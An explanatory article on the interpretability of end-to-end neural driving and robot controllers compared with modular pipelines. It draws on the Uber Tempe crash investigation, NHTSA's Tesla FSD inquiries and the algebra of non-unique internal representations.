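# Why end-to-end neural controllers are hard to interpret

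## From separate modules to one trained network

An end-to-end neural controller is a single trained network that turns sensor readings, such as camera images, into actions, such as a steering command, a planned path or a set of movements for a robot arm. Older self-driving cars and robots, and many current ones, divide this work among separately built modules that form a modular pipeline. The modules usually handle perception (what is around the vehicle), prediction (where those things will go next), planning (what the vehicle should do) and control (how far to turn the wheel and how hard to brake). Each module passes data to the next through an interface, a format that engineers fixed in advance, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A person can read that list, but merging the modules into one network removes most such lists, which makes end-to-end controllers harder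 to interpret.

### One scene, two controllers

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour along a street lined with parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out between two of them, 22 metres ahead.

In a modular pipeline, the perception module turns camera images and, on many cars, distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar) into a list of objects. One entry might be a pedestrian 22 metres ahead and 3 metres right of the car's centre line, moving left at 1.4 metres per second, with confidence 0.92. The prediction module uses this list, usually with a map and each object's recent motion, to estimate a likely path for each object. The pedestrian's path crosses the car's centre line in about two seconds, which is also when the car would get there. The planning module uses the predicted paths and the route to set the car's path and its speed at every point. Here, the car would stay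 in its lane, slow by 3.4 metres per second every second and stop four metres short of the pedestrian's path. The control module converts this plan into brake pressure and steering angle. Engineers develop the modules separately and then join them, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models* (2025). *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners most often use hand-written rules, which often fail to cover the vast number of situations on a road.

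In an end-to-end controller, the same images enter as a grid of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies them by its weights (the numbers set by training), adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. After dozens of layers, the last one outputs, say, six points for the car to pass through over the next three seconds. These points are closer together than they would be on an empty street, so the car brakes. The pedestrian must have changed some of the activations, or the output would have stayed the same. But no engineer chose which activations would change, and the design does not require any of them to correspond to an entry for a pedestrian at 22 metres.

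### Training and testing

A controller's policy is the rule that maps its observations to its actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a robot's policy as π(A | o), the probability it gives to each possible A when it observes o. The observation o combines camera images, a language instruction and the robot's joint state, and A is a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk.

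Most driving networks learn their policy by behaviour cloning. Engineers record the situations an expert, usually a human driver, faced (s) and the action the expert took in each (a). A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to minimise the loss ℓ(π(s), a), averaged over the recording. The loss measures how far the network's action π(s) is from the expert's. The method is simple and needs no hand-written definition of good driving. Its well-known weakness is that the recording contains few images from a car that has strayed from its lane, because competent drivers seldom stray. If the policy lets the car drift half a metre, it receives images unlike those it was trained on, makes a larger error, and the car drifts further. Engineers counter this by adding artificial off-centre images with corrected steering, or by letting the policy drive and recording what the expert would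 do in the situations that arise.

Reinforcement learning does not need the recording. Engineers define a reward for each step, such as one for progress without a collision, and the training algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy that maximises the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) sets out the full formalism. Trial and error with a real car is dangerous, so nearly all of this work on driving happens in simulators. At the time of their survey, Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end driving network trained by reinforcement learning alone that could compete with imitation. They suspected that rewards give too weak a signal to train deep image-processing layers. Reinforcement learning did help when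 engineers first trained those layers in some other way. It has since produced better results on robot arms. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. It more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of its tasks.

Engineers test driving policies in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they feed the policy recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. This is inexpensive and uses real images, but the policy's choices don't change the recording, so the test can't show how it would handle the results of its own mistakes. Open-loop evaluation also penalises sensible alternatives to the human's choice. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a turning lane, where merging now or later may both be fine but only the recorded choice scores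 well. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives on a road or in a simulator, and each action changes what it observes next. Some benchmarks fall between the two, such as NAVSIM, which scores plans on real recordings without letting other traffic react. Chen and colleagues argue that open-loop results are not conclusive evidence of better closed-loop driving, and several well-known systems have only open-loop results.

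### Where a readable interface survives

Researchers disagree about which systems count as "end-to-end". Chen and colleagues reserve the term for fully differentiable programs that turn raw sensor data into a plan or control command. In a differentiable program, the training algorithm can work out how a small change in any weight would change the final output. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term overloaded and use it for any learned driving system whose training centres on the final driving behaviour, however much structure remains inside. For interpretation, it is more useful to sort designs by what the perception side passes to the side that chooses the action.

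| Design | What passes to the planning side | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully modular pipeline | Objects and predicted paths in a fixed format | The pedestrian scene above |
| Learned planner with separate perception | An object list or an overhead drawing of the scene | ChauffeurNet (2019), PlanT (2022) |
| Jointly trained modules | Learned vectors, with readable outputs beside them | UniAD (2023) |
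| Single network from camera to path or steering | Activations only | PilotNet (2016) |
| Vision-language-action model, no action expert | Activations only, in layers shared with language | RT-2 (2023) |
| Vision-language-action model with action expert | Activations that a second set of weights draws on | π0 |

ChauffeurNet and PlanT replace the hand-written planner with a trained one but keep the interface that feeds it. An engineer can still inspect PlanT's input, a list of objects, to check whether it included a particular pedestrian. Guan and colleagues include both systems in their survey of end-to-end driving, but neither would meet Chen and colleagues' definition because neither starts from raw sensor data.

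UniAD has separate modules, but most of what passes between them is not in a form people can read. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a shared image-processing stage, which turns several camera views into one overhead grid of features, and five modules built on it. These track objects, map the road, forecast each object's motion, forecast which patches of ground will be occupied, and plan. The first four pass on queries, which are vectors of learned numbers, many of which stand for a single object or road element. Hu and colleagues prefer queries to boxes because a query can carry more of the surrounding context. The network can also decode the queries into boxes, lanes and paths for people to look at. The motion module starts its forecast from a pedestrian's detected position, but it also uses the tracker's learned vector, which a person cannot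 read directly. The team trained the tracking and mapping modules together for six passes through the data, then everything together for twenty.

The occupancy module's output is also readable, and it directly affects UniAD's plan. After UniAD produces a path, a separate calculation pushes the path away from areas that the module has marked as occupied. In the team's tests, this step cut the collision rate at a three-second horizon from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, but slightly increased the path's error relative to the recorded human path, from 1.76 to 1.81 metres.

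A single network that turns camera images into a path has no readable interface before its output, so the choice of output matters more. A steering angle shows little about what the car is about to do. Guan and colleagues point out that a separate controller can follow a path, and an engineer can check whether it leads to a collision or off the road.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output actions. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term, did this without adding new layers. It divided each dimension of a robot hand's movement into 256 steps and assigned each step a token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, so the model outputs a movement as a short string of tokens. π0, a model from the company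 Physical Intelligence, adds an action expert, a smaller set of weights that produces continuous movements. *Physical AI* (2026) treats π0 as the reference design. The expert uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them along learned directions until they form a chunk of actions. Throughout this process, the expert draws on the activations of the vision-language part.

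Whether that counts as one network or two depends on the definition. Kadam and Parsa count π0 as one, since the expert belongs to the same transformer (the standard architecture of language models) and can access the other part at every layer. They reserve "dual-system" for designs such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1, where a slow vision-language model passes a vector to a fast action module. *UniMPA* (2026) calls any vision-language model with a dedicated flow-matching expert dual-system. Under either definition, there is no interface a person can read, because, as *UniMPA* notes, typically only generic hidden features connect the two parts. *MOJITO* (2026) similarly describes the VLAs used for driving as passing compressed vectors to a separate planner.

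Some robot systems deliberately bring back an interface between two models. In Hi Robot, one model writes the next subtask in words and a π0 controller carries it out. In HAMSTER, one model draws a two-dimensional path for the hand and a second policy follows it.

### From ALVINN to the current robot models

The idea is older than deep learning. Pomerleau's 1989 paper *ALVINN* described a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarse laser image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and activated one of 45 output units for the direction of travel. After training on 1,200 artificial road images, it drove the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing program had recently driven the same course twice as fast with similar accuracy, though on a faster computer. Pomerleau was impressed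 that half an hour of training had matched many months of hand-tuning. He could also plot and interpret the weights of individual units. Networks trained on roads of one width developed units that responded to whole roads, while after training on varied widths, a typical unit responded only to the left edge. He concluded that the data, not the programmer, determined which image features mattered.

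Others took the approach off-road in the 2000s with a small radio-controlled car called DAVE, which averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. Like the later ALVINN work, it learned from images paired with a human driver's steering, as *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) recounts. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) revived the approach on a larger scale at NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their network, later named PilotNet, had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, and they had collected about 72 hours of driving by the time they wrote. Two side cameras showed the road as it would look from a car that was off its line, and the team paired these images with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads, the network steered about 98 per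 cent of the time. The team designed the first layers to extract features and the last three to steer, but noted that end-to-end training makes it impossible to separate the two functions cleanly.

PilotNet could follow lanes but could not take a requested turn, because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the passenger wants to go. Guan and colleagues trace the systems that followed. Conditional imitation learning (2018) gave the network a command such as "turn left" as an extra input. Learning by Cheating (2020) first trained a teacher with access to the simulator's true state, then trained a camera-only student to copy it. Outputs shifted from steering angles to paths, and UniAD combined the driving tasks and organized them around planning. UniAD won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, but *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous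 Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that its evaluation was only open-loop.

The current phase began the same year with RT-2. Brohan and colleagues trained it on web data and on demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, then tested it in about 6,000 trials. The robot could place objects on particular numbers or icons, although its robot data contained no such instructions. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on remote servers and produced only one to three actions a second. Later models are mostly smaller but are trained on much more data. According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, while a newer group has under one billion and runs on consumer graphics cards. π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and GR00T N1.7 on 20,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people. Similar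 models exist for driving, including EMMA (2025), which outputs its planned path as text.

### Why engineers merge the parts

Separately trained modules are optimized for different objectives. Engineers usually score an object detector by mean average precision, which gives a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same weight as one stepping into the road. The planner's goal is a safe and comfortable drive. Joint training uses the final task to determine what the earlier layers should get right. Bojarski and colleagues argue that people choose intermediate targets such as lane detection "for ease of human interpretation", which does not guarantee the best driving. UniAD's tracker, for example, scored 0.359 on a standard accuracy measure, below the 0.378 of a system built around tracking. Hu and colleagues accepted this trade-off because perception in UniAD exists to support planning.

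Hand-written interfaces also lose information. The pedestrian's entry on the object list has no field for a turned head or a phone in the hand, so a planner that receives only the list cannot use either. Errors also accumulate, because each module treats the previous module's output as correct. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors, information bottlenecks, handcrafted filters and mismatched objectives among the standing problems of modular systems. Hu and colleagues report a scene in which the planned path stayed reasonable even though the tracking output had missed objects. A planner that received only the object list could not have done this. Learned representations have bottlenecks too, as Chen and colleagues note, but training determines what a merged network discards.

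End-to-end training also makes data easier to obtain. A recording of human driving already contains the right answer for every frame, so nobody has to draw boxes around pedestrians, and a larger fleet yields more training material at little extra cost. Chen and colleagues claim only the "potential" to improve by scaling training resources. Results with robots partly support this. LingBot-VLA's developers report steady gains as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, but tests on RT-1, the forerunner of RT-2, suggested that variety in the data matters more than volume.

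Dropping the modules can also save computing time. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) measured UniAD at 465 milliseconds per planning step. Tracking, mapping and the two kinds of forecast took 72 per cent of that time. A design without those modules took 138 milliseconds per step.

Despite these arguments, it is hard to establish how much better merged systems drive. Bojarski and colleagues argued that joint optimisation would "eventually" perform better, but did not compare their network with a modular system. The closest thing to a controlled test is the UniAD team's ablations, in which they removed modules and retrained the network. With the planner alone, the planned path missed the recorded one by 1.13 metres on average and the collision rate was 0.77 per cent. With all five modules, the figures fell to 1.00 metre and 0.43 per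 cent. A version with the same tasks as separate branches on a shared base did worst, at 1.15 metres and 0.94 per cent. These tests were all open-loop, and none of the three versions was a pipeline of separately trained modules, so the results cannot show whether merged systems drive better than the older design. They do suggest that a network performs better when it keeps some of the pipeline's structure. Guan and colleagues accordingly think researchers should ask which interfaces must stay fixed for safety, debugging and evaluation, rather than argue over whether to choose modular or end-to-end designs.

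## How a fault is located in a modular pipeline, and what one network leaves to inspect

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software, and an operator supervised from behind the wheel. The software was a modular pipeline that recorded the main values its modules exchanged. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used this recording to find where the software had failed.

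### What the Uber car recorded

A lidar unit, eight radars and a set of cameras supplied data to the perception module, which classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" if it was unknown. The prediction module then gave the object a goal based on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was usually given the goal of continuing along that lane. The module combined the object's goal with its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it, to produce several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's route, the car changed its plan.

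Two design rules turned out to be critical. Whenever perception changed an object's class, prediction stopped using the object's tracking history. And objects classed as "other" had no goal, so prediction treated them as stationary. In its final report, NTSB set out the last seconds in a table, with these main entries:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
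| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
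| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The woman was walking across the road throughout, but none of the paths the system predicted for her crossed it. The class column shows that one fault was in perception, which never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the system's design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

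The path column shows another fault in prediction. The sensors had measured the woman's movement from the median towards the car's lane, but each time her class changed, the prediction module started again without her earlier positions. Keeping that history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, her class had stayed the same long enough for the module to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there.

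At 1.5 seconds, the prediction module's output was only a stationary object, so steering around her was a reasonable plan. But the car planned to pass on the right, the direction she was walking, and within 0.3 seconds the plan became impossible.

The remaining fault was in the rules for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The car then held back its braking for one second, called action suppression, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a collision after the second had passed, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gradually. The entries at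 1.2 and 0.2 seconds show these rules working as Uber designed them.

The recorded speeds and distances also give a rough idea of how much each fault mattered. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). Within Uber's limits, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and about 16 metres more before stopping. So it could have stopped in time if the software had recognised the danger at least a little over two seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained.

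Even then, hard braking might have saved her. The XC90 had its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking system on, and the car began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

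Because each fault corresponded to a particular rule, Uber could change the rules one at a time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the changes. The prediction module now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version classed the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version also contained other changes, the result does not show which repair would have saved her.

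The probable cause NTSB named was not one of these software faults but the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Investigators located the software faults using the recording from the modules, but they needed a camera pointing at the driver's seat to learn about the operator.

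### The same crash with a single network

Suppose a single network had been driving the car, with the same sensors and the same result. Its record would hold the sensor data, the car's speed and motion, the path the network planned at each moment, and the commands to the brakes and steering. Engineers could also store the network's activations, or recompute them later by running the sensor data through the same weights, if they had kept any state the network carried over from earlier moments. If they had trained the network to produce readable outputs in addition to the path, such as boxes around objects, the record could include those too.

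Investigators could answer some of the Tempe questions from this record, but not others:

| Question | Uber's record | Record of a single network |
|---|---|---|
| When could the sensors detect her? | Time of first radar detection | Visible in the sensor data |
| What did the software take her for? | Class label | No label, unless a side output supplies one |
| Where did it expect her to go? | Predicted path | Only the car's own planned path |
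| Did it use her earlier positions? | Entry for missing tracking history | Perhaps somewhere in the activations |
| When did it respond to the danger? | Start of action suppression | The moment the planned path slows or turns |
| Why did it not brake sooner? | Class, prediction and the one-second rule | No written rule to consult |
| Was the operator watching? | Cabin camera | Cabin camera |

Besides reading the single network's record, engineers could edit the woman out of the images, run the network again and compare the planned paths. If the paths began to differ three seconds before impact, the network must have been responding to that part of the image by then. But this would not show what kind of object the network had identified her as.

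That matters because different faults can produce the same planned path. If the network's path had continued at full speed until the last second, its early layers might have failed to separate a dark coat from a dark road, or they might have detected a person whom later layers represented as waiting at the kerb. The network might also have represented a person crossing and still output that path, if its training recordings contained few drivers braking in such a scene. More images of people at night could help if the network had failed to detect her, but not if it had detected her and planned badly. In Uber's pipeline, the pedestrian's class and predicted path distinguish these cases directly.

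A side output would narrow the possible explanations but not establish which one is right. A box around the woman would show that the branch drawing the boxes had found her, but not that the planned path depended on the same information. In the UniAD scene, for example, the path stayed reasonable although the tracker had missed objects.

### What US regulators asked Tesla

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Both require the driver to supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has been investigating several aspects of FSD, and its questions resemble the columns of the Tempe table.

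In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws while using FSD, for example by running red lights or entering lanes for oncoming traffic. It was then reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Carrier Management, 2025). In December, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), requesting a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. NHTSA required Tesla to state how FSD had perceived and classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it had done so accurately, and whether this conflicted with its map. It asked separately about the movement FSD had planned, its alerts and the driver's actions, and also requested the "failure mechanism(s)".

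These items distinguish a car that mistook a red light for green from one that classified the light correctly and planned to cross anyway. Tesla can answer them only if it can separate perception from planning. A company with a modular pipeline could copy the light's classification and the planned path from its logs. With a single network, the company would have to rely on a side output for the classification, and that output might not match what the planned path depended on.

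A repair can reveal little about the underlying fault, as Tesla's known response to one cluster of violations shows. Some of the early reports came from a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and EVMagz quotes Tesla as telling regulators that it had "taken action to address the issue at this intersection." That statement is consistent with correcting a map, adding training examples or changing a rule.

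Another investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA (2026) said it would assess whether FSD could detect that poor visibility had degraded its performance and alert the driver in time to respond.

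By July 2026, NHTSA was examining nine crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked how long FSD took to recognise each kind of obstruction after it came into view, and how long it then took to alert the driver. It also asked for the confidence value that triggers each alert, drawings of the planned path that included the relevant road users, and the error counts and cutoff points of two components that Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Neither of NHTSA's letters states to what extent FSD is a single network, but these requests suggest that at least FSD's check for poor visibility produces values that a person can read.

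NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect the poor visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. In several cases, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Investigators probably learned this from a readable display or list of vehicles, but a vehicle missing from that list would not by itself explain the driving. Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes, but the agency was not convinced that Tesla's updates had fixed the problem.

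### Two cars that stopped on freeways

The public still cannot tell which driver-assistance system was in use in two fatal Tesla crashes in October 2025. Popa (2026) summarises reporting by the website Electrek in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. On 6 October, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, where one lorry struck it and pushed it into another. On 31 October, another Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died.

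US manufacturers must report such crashes if driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of impact. For both cars, Tesla reported a speed of zero and a status of "Verified Engaged". It redacted its description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, calling them confidential business information. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that this makes it impossible to tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD. It suggests that the cars may have stopped for obstacles that did not exist, which drivers call phantom braking, or that the system may have stopped them because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill.

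Later crashes raise the same difficulty. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey for which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been engaged but redacted the details. The driver could have taken over before the car left the road, as *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (UA.News) notes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further cases with redacted records.

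Investigators can use an unredacted log to establish who was in control. In June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first said that driver assistance had been engaged. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that the NTSB's preliminary investigation found the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. Pedal position is a single number with a fixed meaning, so investigators can read it whatever kind of network is driving. It doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal, though he said he had passed out.

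### Withheld information and unreadable information

Most of the gaps in public knowledge about these Tesla crashes are unrelated to neural networks. Tesla knows which software version each car was running and has chosen not to publish it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation, and nearly all were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 and then sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

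Redacted information can still reach the regulator, because under NHTSA's procedure a company submits a full version to the agency and a redacted one for the public. A company that fails to answer properly can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Late reporting is a separate problem. NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

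Tesla can also release data quickly, as it did in the Texas case, when its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted the accelerator reading and the car's speed while other crash descriptions remained confidential. The NTSB's preliminary findings later supported his account, but outsiders cannot judge a system fairly if its maker chooses which logs they see.

Some information may never have been saved in a usable form, in which case a court order could not recover it. Tesla's report on the New Jersey crash listed telematics data, which the car had sent wirelessly, but did not indicate that the company had video or data from the car's crash recorder.

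Suppose Tesla released everything it had about the two freeway stops, and the cars had saved all the relevant data. If a driver had fallen asleep, the log might show a series of unanswered alerts followed by a planned stop, which would explain what happened. If there were no alerts and the video showed an empty lane ahead, investigators would need to find out why the car had braked. In a modular pipeline, they could check the object list for a false obstacle and, if the list was empty, examine the planner. With a single network, they might find only a planned path whose speeds fell to zero and the activations that produced it. The reason for the stop would be encoded in those activations, but releasing them would not be enough for anyone to identify it.

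### Are modular pipelines opaque too?

The comparison so far favours modular pipelines, but the Tempe recording also shows that they can be hard to interpret. Their perception modules are usually neural networks themselves, so an engineer may be able to read a module's output without understanding how the module produced it. NTSB's table shows the woman's class switching between vehicle and "other". Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives a reason why the software never classed her as a pedestrian, but does not explain what in the lidar data made the class switch. An engineer who wanted that answer would face the same problem as with an end-to-end controller, but in a smaller network with a narrower task.

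NTSB could find the fault easily because Uber's engineers had written it down as a rule, but that rule also helped to cause the crash. Uber's sensors had measured the woman's movement across the road, and the rule made the prediction module ignore it. A network trained to turn sensor data directly into a path has no such rule, and might have learned that anything moving steadily towards the car's lane is dangerous, whatever its class. The rule was still in use at the time of the crash, even though engineers could read it and Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

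Errors also spread through the pipeline, which makes the faulty module harder to identify. After the object was misclassified, the prediction module lost its history and reported it as stationary, and the planner steered towards the place where the woman was heading. Several log entries can look wrong because of one mistake or because of separate mistakes that coincided. Uber's retest could not distinguish between these possibilities because it changed several parts of the software at once.

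These objections show that an interface does not explain everything behind it, and that it can make a car drive worse. But engineers can still use it to test one side at a time, which is its main use in diagnosis. Uber's engineers could have taken the entry at 3.9 seconds, changed "vehicle" to "pedestrian", supplied the pedestrian's measured speed and run only prediction and planning. If the car then braked, the fault that mattered was in perception, and if it did not, there was another fault in prediction or planning. They could not run this test on a single network, because it contains no value labelled "vehicle" to change.

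### General Motors' case for a middle course

Some developers claim that they can combine a trained network with readable parts and keep the benefits of both. Pratik Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, makes this argument in *Compound AI* (2026). He says modular systems are easy to inspect and test part by part but adapt poorly to new places and rare situations. End-to-end systems, he says, improve with large amounts of driving data but are opaque and hard to validate. He concedes that adding safety rules around an end-to-end network leaves its internal processes just as hard to interpret.

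In GM's proposed design, shared layers process the sensor data. One part of the system uses their output to produce readable object tracks and a map. The path planner receives the tracks and map, along with the learned vectors from the shared layers. Fixed checks for physics, drivable space and safety margins then act directly on the planned path.

Agarwal says that this makes it clearer which component is responsible "when something goes wrong". That seems right for the fixed checks, because engineers can log which check changed a path and by how much. The claim is weaker for the planner. Since it receives the learned vectors as well as the tracks, it can respond to a pedestrian missing from the tracks or ignore one listed there. The vectors can preserve some of the information that a strict interface loses, as Uber's did, but engineers can no longer conclude from correct tracks that the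 planner was working from correct information. They could remove the tracks and measure how far the path changes, but Agarwal reports no such test, and no crash or near miss that GM diagnosed with the design.

GM plans to use this one system for its whole range, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, so it has a commercial reason to describe the design as both scalable and easy for regulators to check. Tesla has a different incentive because it already sells FSD by subscription, and the public statements that NHTSA collected in its July letter mostly promote what the system can do. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA chose these examples to study what drivers are led to expect, so they are not a fair sample of Tesla's views on engineering. Still, an investigation into whether FSD can detect when its cameras cannot see the road gives reason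 to question such statements.

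## Why joint training leaves internal states without fixed meanings

The NTSB could see how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian in Tempe because Uber had built one part of it to output classes. End-to-end training does not require the layers inside a network to do this, and simple algebra shows that many different internal states can then produce the same driving.

We can write the controller as a = g(f(x)), where x is the sensor data, f is the earlier part of the network, g is the later part and a is the action. The middle state, h = f(x), is the activations that pass from f to g. We can split the network between any two layers, as long as h includes everything g uses. In a modular pipeline, f would be perception, g the planner and h the object list.

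### How the training signal reaches the earlier layers

In a modular pipeline, engineers can train f and g separately. People label each recording with the correct object list h\*, and the training algorithm minimises two losses:

L₁ = ℓ(f(x), h\*) and L₂ = ℓ(g(h\*), a\*)

where a\* is the expert's action. If f outputs 25 metres for an obstacle that is 40 metres away, L₁ rises, whatever the planner would have done with that number. End-to-end training has a single loss:

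L = ℓ(g(f(x)), a\*)

The algorithm adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how L changes when that weight changes. For the weights of f, written θ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂h · ∂h/∂θ

The correct object list h\* does not appear in this product. Information about the error reaches f only through ∂a/∂h, the effect of the middle state on the action, which depends on g. Suppose one entry of h happens to track the distance to the nearest pedestrian, but g gives it a weight of zero. The matching entry of ∂a/∂h is then zero, so training does nothing to correct errors in the distance. If g does respond to the entry, training moves it towards whatever value would have produced a better action with g's current weights, which need not be the true distance.

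Naming the parts of a network does not fix what their internal states mean. A designer may use the layout to suggest roles, such as one block of layers for vision and another for planning, but *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) points out that "nothing enforces" these roles during training.

### Many middle states for one behaviour

Let T be an invertible function, one that a second function T⁻¹ can undo. Replace f with T∘f, which applies f and then T, and replace g with g∘T⁻¹, which undoes T and then applies g. The new controller outputs

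g(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

The action is unchanged for every input, so the loss and the result of every driving test are too. Only the middle state has changed. If h was the pair (distance, speed) = (40, 20) and T takes the sum and the difference, the new middle state is (60, 20). An engineer who looked only at this scene might mistake the second number for the speed, but if the obstacle were 50 metres away and the speed were still 20, that number would be 30.

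The argument applies to any T for which the layers on either side can absorb T and T⁻¹. If there is no non-linear function between those layers, T can be any invertible matrix. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of multiplying a language model's word vectors by a random matrix M and the next weights by M⁻¹, which produces an identical model with different axes. Many layers apply a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each unit separately. At these layers, the matrix changes that can be absorbed are mostly limited to reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers. Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages features to line up with single units but does not ensure it.

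These alternatives can be close together. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) follows a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network. The hidden activations change continuously along the walk, while the output stays the same.

A middle state can also contain information that the controller never uses. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, appends a quantity q(x) to the middle state and extends g to ignore it. If q(x) is a pedestrian's position, an engineer could read that position from the activations, yet the car would drive exactly as before. Sevetlidis proves more generally that behaviour establishes a property of the middle state only if every permitted pair of f and g that produces the behaviour gives the middle state that property.

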